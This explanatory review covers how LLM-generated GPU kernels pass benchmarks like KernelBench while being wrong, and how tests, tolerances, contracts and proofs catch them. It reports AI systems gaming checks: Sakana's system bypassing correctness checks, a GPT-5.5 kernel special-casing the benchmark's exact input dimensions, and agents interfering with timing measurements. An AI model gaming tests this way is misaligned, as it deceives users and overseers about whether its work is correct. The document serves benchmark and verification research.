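In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write kernels for KernelBench and then repeatedly improve them. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times and released about 30,000 kernels as a "verified" dataset. Outside analysts couldn't confirm the speedups. The company admitted that the system had avoided the correctness check altogether in a number of cases (quoted in an update to the article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

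The team published a correction in September. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports an average speedup of 3.13 times for a revised system on the 200 tasks in levels 1 and 2. The average fell to 1.49 times when the team excluded the tasks it considered flawed.

That drop doesn't measure how many kernels were wrong. Lange and colleagues excluded nearly 90 tasks, about 60 of them only because a language model had judged the reference program inefficient. One of these tasks is to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference does a full matrix multiplication, mostly with zeros. The kernel multiplies each row of the ordinary matrix by a single number, which gives the same result 51 times as fast.

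Another kernel was 124 times as fast as the reference. Part of its task applies softmax to lists containing one number. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, so the result here is always 1, and the kernel uses that constant instead of calculating it. An equivalence checker would accept this shortcut too. The fault is in the task, which includes work that can't affect the result.

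Biberstein and colleagues measured wrong kernels directly. They took 6,988 level-2 kernels from Sakana's dataset, all of which had passed KernelBench's tests, and examined them with an equivalence checker called Dirigo. A test compares every output for one input, whereas Dirigo compares one output position for all inputs:

1. It records the operations that each program performs.
2. It picks a position in the output and works backwards to the input values that affect it, which gives one formula for each program.
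3. The solver Z3 looks for input values that make the two formulas differ.

This approach works because a fault in a kernel usually affects many output positions, even if only unusual inputs trigger it. The half-sum kernel described earlier could be wrong at any position, so checking one was enough to expose the fault. That kernel runs about two million threads, which are copies of the same code working on different parts of the data. Dirigo represents the thread number as an unknown so that it can analyze many threads at once, and splits the analysis only where the code treats some threads differently.

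Biberstein and colleagues report the following results:

| Verdict | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 600 | 8.6% |
| Correct at every output position | 1,646 | 23.6% |
| Neither | 4,742 | 67.9% |

At least one in twelve of these accepted kernels was therefore wrong. The share could be higher, because Dirigo didn't settle most cases. But it found 97.3 percent of the faults within two minutes, so the undecided kernels probably contain few more faults of the kinds it finds easily. The dataset has several kernels per task, and the system built new kernels from earlier ones, so the 600 wrong kernels probably don't come from 600 separate mistakes.

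A smaller audit of level 1 gave a higher figure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) sampled three kernels per task and used the language model o3-mini to look for flaws and write a test for each one. After checking the tests by hand, the researchers concluded that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percent. They also criticized the benchmark for not varying the size or memory layout of its inputs. If their tests varied either, the audit applied a stricter specification than Dirigo, which keeps the input size fixed.

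### Hidden tests with different values

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested kernels from seven language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model wrote five kernels per task, and the fastest one that passed counted as its result. The standard inputs contain only numbers between 0 and 1, so the hidden tests used those inputs unchanged, multiplied by 3, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs reversed.

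On 35 of the 250 tasks (14 percent), at least one of the seven models produced a kernel that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones. Of these tasks, 26 were in level 1. One such kernel was enough for a task to count, so the share of accepted kernels that failed was probably well below 14 percent.

The fastest kernel in the study was one of the failures. Its task was to apply ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, to a large array. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged if the array had exactly the benchmark's dimensions, and applied ReLU otherwise. The standard inputs had no negative numbers, so the kernel passed, with a speedup of 374 times. It failed when the signs of the inputs were reversed.

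The prompt included the code that generates the test inputs, so the model could fit its program to those inputs. The sample bound from the counting arguments therefore doesn't apply. Choosing the fastest passing kernel also favored the shortcut.

Other failures looked like ordinary mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculated the variance of a set of numbers as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make the result wrong. For the numbers 10,000 and 10,002, the two terms are 100,020,002 and 100,020,001, so the variance is 1. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so both terms round to 100,020,000 and the formula returns 0. The kernel's largest error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but rose to 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

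In this study, GPT-5.5's average speedup over PyTorch fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, so its kernels were slower on average. Most of the drop came from using a faster PyTorch setting as the baseline, and only a small part came from rejecting incorrect kernels.

### The 453 surviving kernels

Zhang and colleagues then reviewed the 453 kernels that passed the hidden tests and still ran faster than PyTorch. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read the code of each kernel and judged whether it was correct:

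| Flagged by | Kernels | What the researchers concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 6 | 4 improper shortcuts, 2 legitimate optimizations |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 only | 8 | Incorrect algebra, with outputs within the tolerance |
| GPT-5.5 only | 34 | Mostly differences on unusual inputs, such as invalid numbers |
| Neither | 405 | No fault reported |

The paper emphasizes the four shortcuts, which make up 0.9 percent of the survivors. The eight kernels with incorrect algebra are also spurious by the paper's own description, which brings the total to 12, or 2.6 percent. If the 34 disputed cases also count, the share is about 10 percent. The true share may be higher, because both models could have missed the same fault.

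The clearest error among the four was in a kernel from the model Kimi K2.6. Its task has a table of about a billion predictions and a list of targets, each +1 or −1. The reference multiplies each column by its target and averages a score over the table, but the kernel applies the targets to the rows. With standard inputs, both averages depend almost entirely on how many targets are +1, so they typically differ by only about 0.00001, which is below the tolerance of 0.001. The task outputs a single number, so the tests have very little to compare.

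Another of the four is harder to call wrong. The kernel is meant to compute running products along each row of a table, but it stops when the product becomes exactly zero and leaves zeros in the rest of the row. Zero times any finite number is zero, so this changes the answer only if the rest of the row contains infinity or NaN (not a number).

For these four tasks, Zhang and colleagues removed the test inputs from the prompt and had the models write new kernels. None of the new kernels used the old shortcut. This suggests that hiding the test inputs helps, although four tasks are too few to show how much.

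### When an array of zeros passes

A tolerance can be so loose that a kernel doesn't need to compute anything. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, examined the first 60 level-1 tasks. For 16-bit numbers, KernelBench accepts an output value if

|output − correct value| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |correct value|

If the output is zero, the left side is the size of the correct value, so zero passes whenever that size is below about 0.0101.

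The softmax task has rows of 393,216 numbers. The correct outputs in each row add up to 1, so their average is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The permitted error is about 4,000 times as large. An array of zeros would pass on four of the 60 tasks:

| Task | Largest correct value | Zeros pass with 32-bit numbers (tolerance 0.0001) | Zeros pass with 16-bit numbers (tolerance 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
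| Softmax | 0.000004 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius normalization | 0.00004 | yes | yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | no | yes |
| L2 normalization | 0.0068 | no | yes |

Two wrong softmax kernels passed this way. One applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its output values averaged about 0.001, still far below the tolerance. It ran 1.74 times as fast as the reference, and the researchers considered it their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3 percent of its output and appeared to run 283 times as fast as the reference. The researchers investigated it because that speed was physically impossible.

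Agarwal and colleagues point out that both kernels came from ordinary sampling, and that nobody had trained the model to score well on the benchmark. Such training could make these kernels more common. For example, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used a reward that is zero for a kernel that fails its tests and rises with speed for one that passes, though they added other checks to catch cheating.

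The weakness was partly known by then. A year earlier, Lange and colleagues had excluded the softmax task because its outputs were too small to compare meaningfully.

### Rejected submissions in SOL-ExecBench

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) describe an Nvidia benchmark of 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. They ran AI agents on every task and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent, for what they call reward hacking. Many of the rejected kernels may have computed the right values, so 14.5 percent isn't the rate of incorrect programs.

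The largest group, 259 kernels or 6.4 percent of all submissions, used lower precision than the task required. These kernels calculated with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which have about three significant digits, and converted the results to 32-bit numbers, which have about seven. This saves time but loses accuracy. Most of the other 330 interfered with the benchmark's measurements.

Whether a lower-precision kernel is wrong depends on how accurate the result has to be. Lin and colleagues accept some, provided the input and output formats match and the results meet a tight tolerance. The 6.4 percent figure therefore measures violations of the benchmark's precision rules, and another benchmark could reasonably accept some of those kernels.

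SOL-ExecBench also rejects an output that is all zeros when the correct one isn't. That check alone would miss the kernel that wrote only 0.3 percent of its output. The benchmark's tolerances for ordinary 16-bit and 32-bit tasks are a better safeguard. To set them, it runs the reference repeatedly on random inputs, measures how large an error it needs to allow, and adds a 25 percent margin. For softmax, this should give a tolerance far below 0.01.

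### Relative tolerances and other input sizes

The main check that Agarwal and colleagues propose divides the overall size of the error by that of the correct array and requires the result to be below 0.02. An array of zeros scores exactly 1. The kernel that used blocks of 1,024 scores about 383, because its values are about 384 times the correct ones. They also check known properties of the result, such as softmax rows adding up to 1.

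A relative tolerance catches small but wrong outputs, though not the ReLU shortcut, whose output on positive inputs is exactly right. A tolerance can also be too strict. When Zhang and colleagues tightened theirs from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of level-1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99 to 83 percent. They attribute the drop mainly to rounding in kernels that add many numbers in a different but valid order.

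Testing other input sizes catches a different kind of fault. Suppose a kernel processes 256 numbers at a time and ignores any left over. It works on 1,024 numbers, which make four full blocks, but on 1,000 it ignores the last 232. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* tested this approach on 24 kernels, using a more precise 64-bit reference. The tests caught all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. The researchers assembled the set themselves, so the result shows that such tests work but not how common these faults are.

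Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept the sizes fixed. A kernel written for one size can be faster because the number of times each loop runs is fixed at compile time. One of the two kernels they cleared was 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch and handled only up to 64 channels, the number in its task. It is wrong for 128 channels only if the specification includes that size. Testing other sizes alone would have missed the ReLU shortcut, which worked properly whenever the size changed, so a benchmark meant to accept general-purpose kernels needs to vary both sizes and values.

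Lange and colleagues added varied input settings to their own benchmark and had language models inspect kernels before they were tested. The model that looked for numerical errors was right 73 percent of the time on a balanced set of 30 kernels, where guessing would be right half the time. The models weren't accurate enough to replace the tests, but using them as a filter helped raise the share of valid kernels from 55–70 percent to 80–85 percent on one group of tasks.

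### Written contracts for kernels

Several of these disputes arise because nobody wrote down which sizes, number formats and errors a kernel must handle. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) proposes a written contract with eight parts, including the permitted inputs, the reference calculation, the tolerance and a procedure for testing the kernel. For example, a contract could settle the case above by stating that the kernel must work for up to 64 channels.

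One of Veit's examples covers attention, a central operation in language models. It permits sizes of 64, 128 or 256 for one array dimension and sets a separate tolerance for each of two number formats. The test procedure uses 1,024 random inputs for each configuration. Veit derives the tolerance from the number format and the operation, because an existing kernel would automatically pass a tolerance copied from its own measured error.

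Every contract must also come with a correct kernel and a faulty one that passes basic tests. If the contract's tests can't distinguish the two, they are too weak. This is a useful safeguard, but it shows only that the tests catch one known fault. A kernel that is wrong on 0.1 percent of inputs would pass 1,024 random tests about 36 percent of the time.

The evidence for contracts is retrospective so far. Veit applied them to three past incidents, including Sakana's, and identified a violated requirement in each. This shows how contracts can describe known failures, but not how many new ones they would catch.

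### Proofs for GPU code

Equivalence checkers can find faults that tests miss by chance, including some that depend on timing. GPU threads run in no fixed order unless the code makes them wait for each other. In a *data race*, one thread may read a shared value before another has written it. The result may then be wrong, but a test will pass whenever the threads happen to run in a harmless order.

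Driscoll and colleagues' checker, Volta, looks for data races as it builds its formulas. It runs each thread symbolically until the thread must wait, and records every shared memory location the thread reads or writes. If two threads use the same location in conflicting ways, Volta reports a race. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if Volta finds no races, every order of the threads gives the same result, so it needs to analyze only one.

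Volta can also compare programs that use different algorithms. A simple softmax program divides each e^x by the sum of all the exponentials in its row. A faster version, used in the attention routine FlashAttention, first subtracts the largest number, M, from every x. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, e^(−M), so the result doesn't change. Volta proves that the two versions are equal even though the faster one updates M as it runs.

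The proof applies only to fixed array sizes and to code whose branches and memory addresses are known in advance. Volta also compares the work of each group of threads separately, so it can't handle optimizations that move work between groups. Dirigo has similar limits on sizes and branches. These restrictions matter less for KernelBench, whose tasks have fixed sizes, than for a general library.

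In *LARK*, Constantinides and Cheng (2026) use AI agents to prove that each kernel matches its PyTorch reference. People first check the definitions of the basic operations. The agents then divide the kernel into smaller pieces and write the proof, and the proof checker Lean checks every step. A mistaken proof attempt therefore wastes time but can't make a wrong kernel pass.

With this method, the model GLM 5.3 verified 10 of 12 single-operation kernels, and Opus 5.5 verified all five of the more complex ones. Constantinides and Cheng also applied the method to 10 kernels chosen at random from widely used software for running language models. They verified nine and found a previously unknown data race in the tenth. The sample is small, but it shows the method works on code already in use.

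Dirigo, Volta, LARK and Mirage's random tests with proven error bounds all treat floating-point arithmetic as exact, so they can accept a kernel that fails because of rounding or overflow. For example, a kernel might replace the FlashAttention version of softmax with the simple one. The two are equal in exact arithmetic, but e^100 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. For a row of 100s, the simple version divides infinity by infinity and returns an invalid result, while the original returns the correct one. The faulty variance formula would pass an exact-arithmetic proof for the same reason.

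*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) includes floating-point arithmetic in its Lean proofs and uses a second tool, VerCors, to check memory and thread safety. It found faults in machine-written kernels that had passed both ordinary tests and checks based on exact arithmetic.
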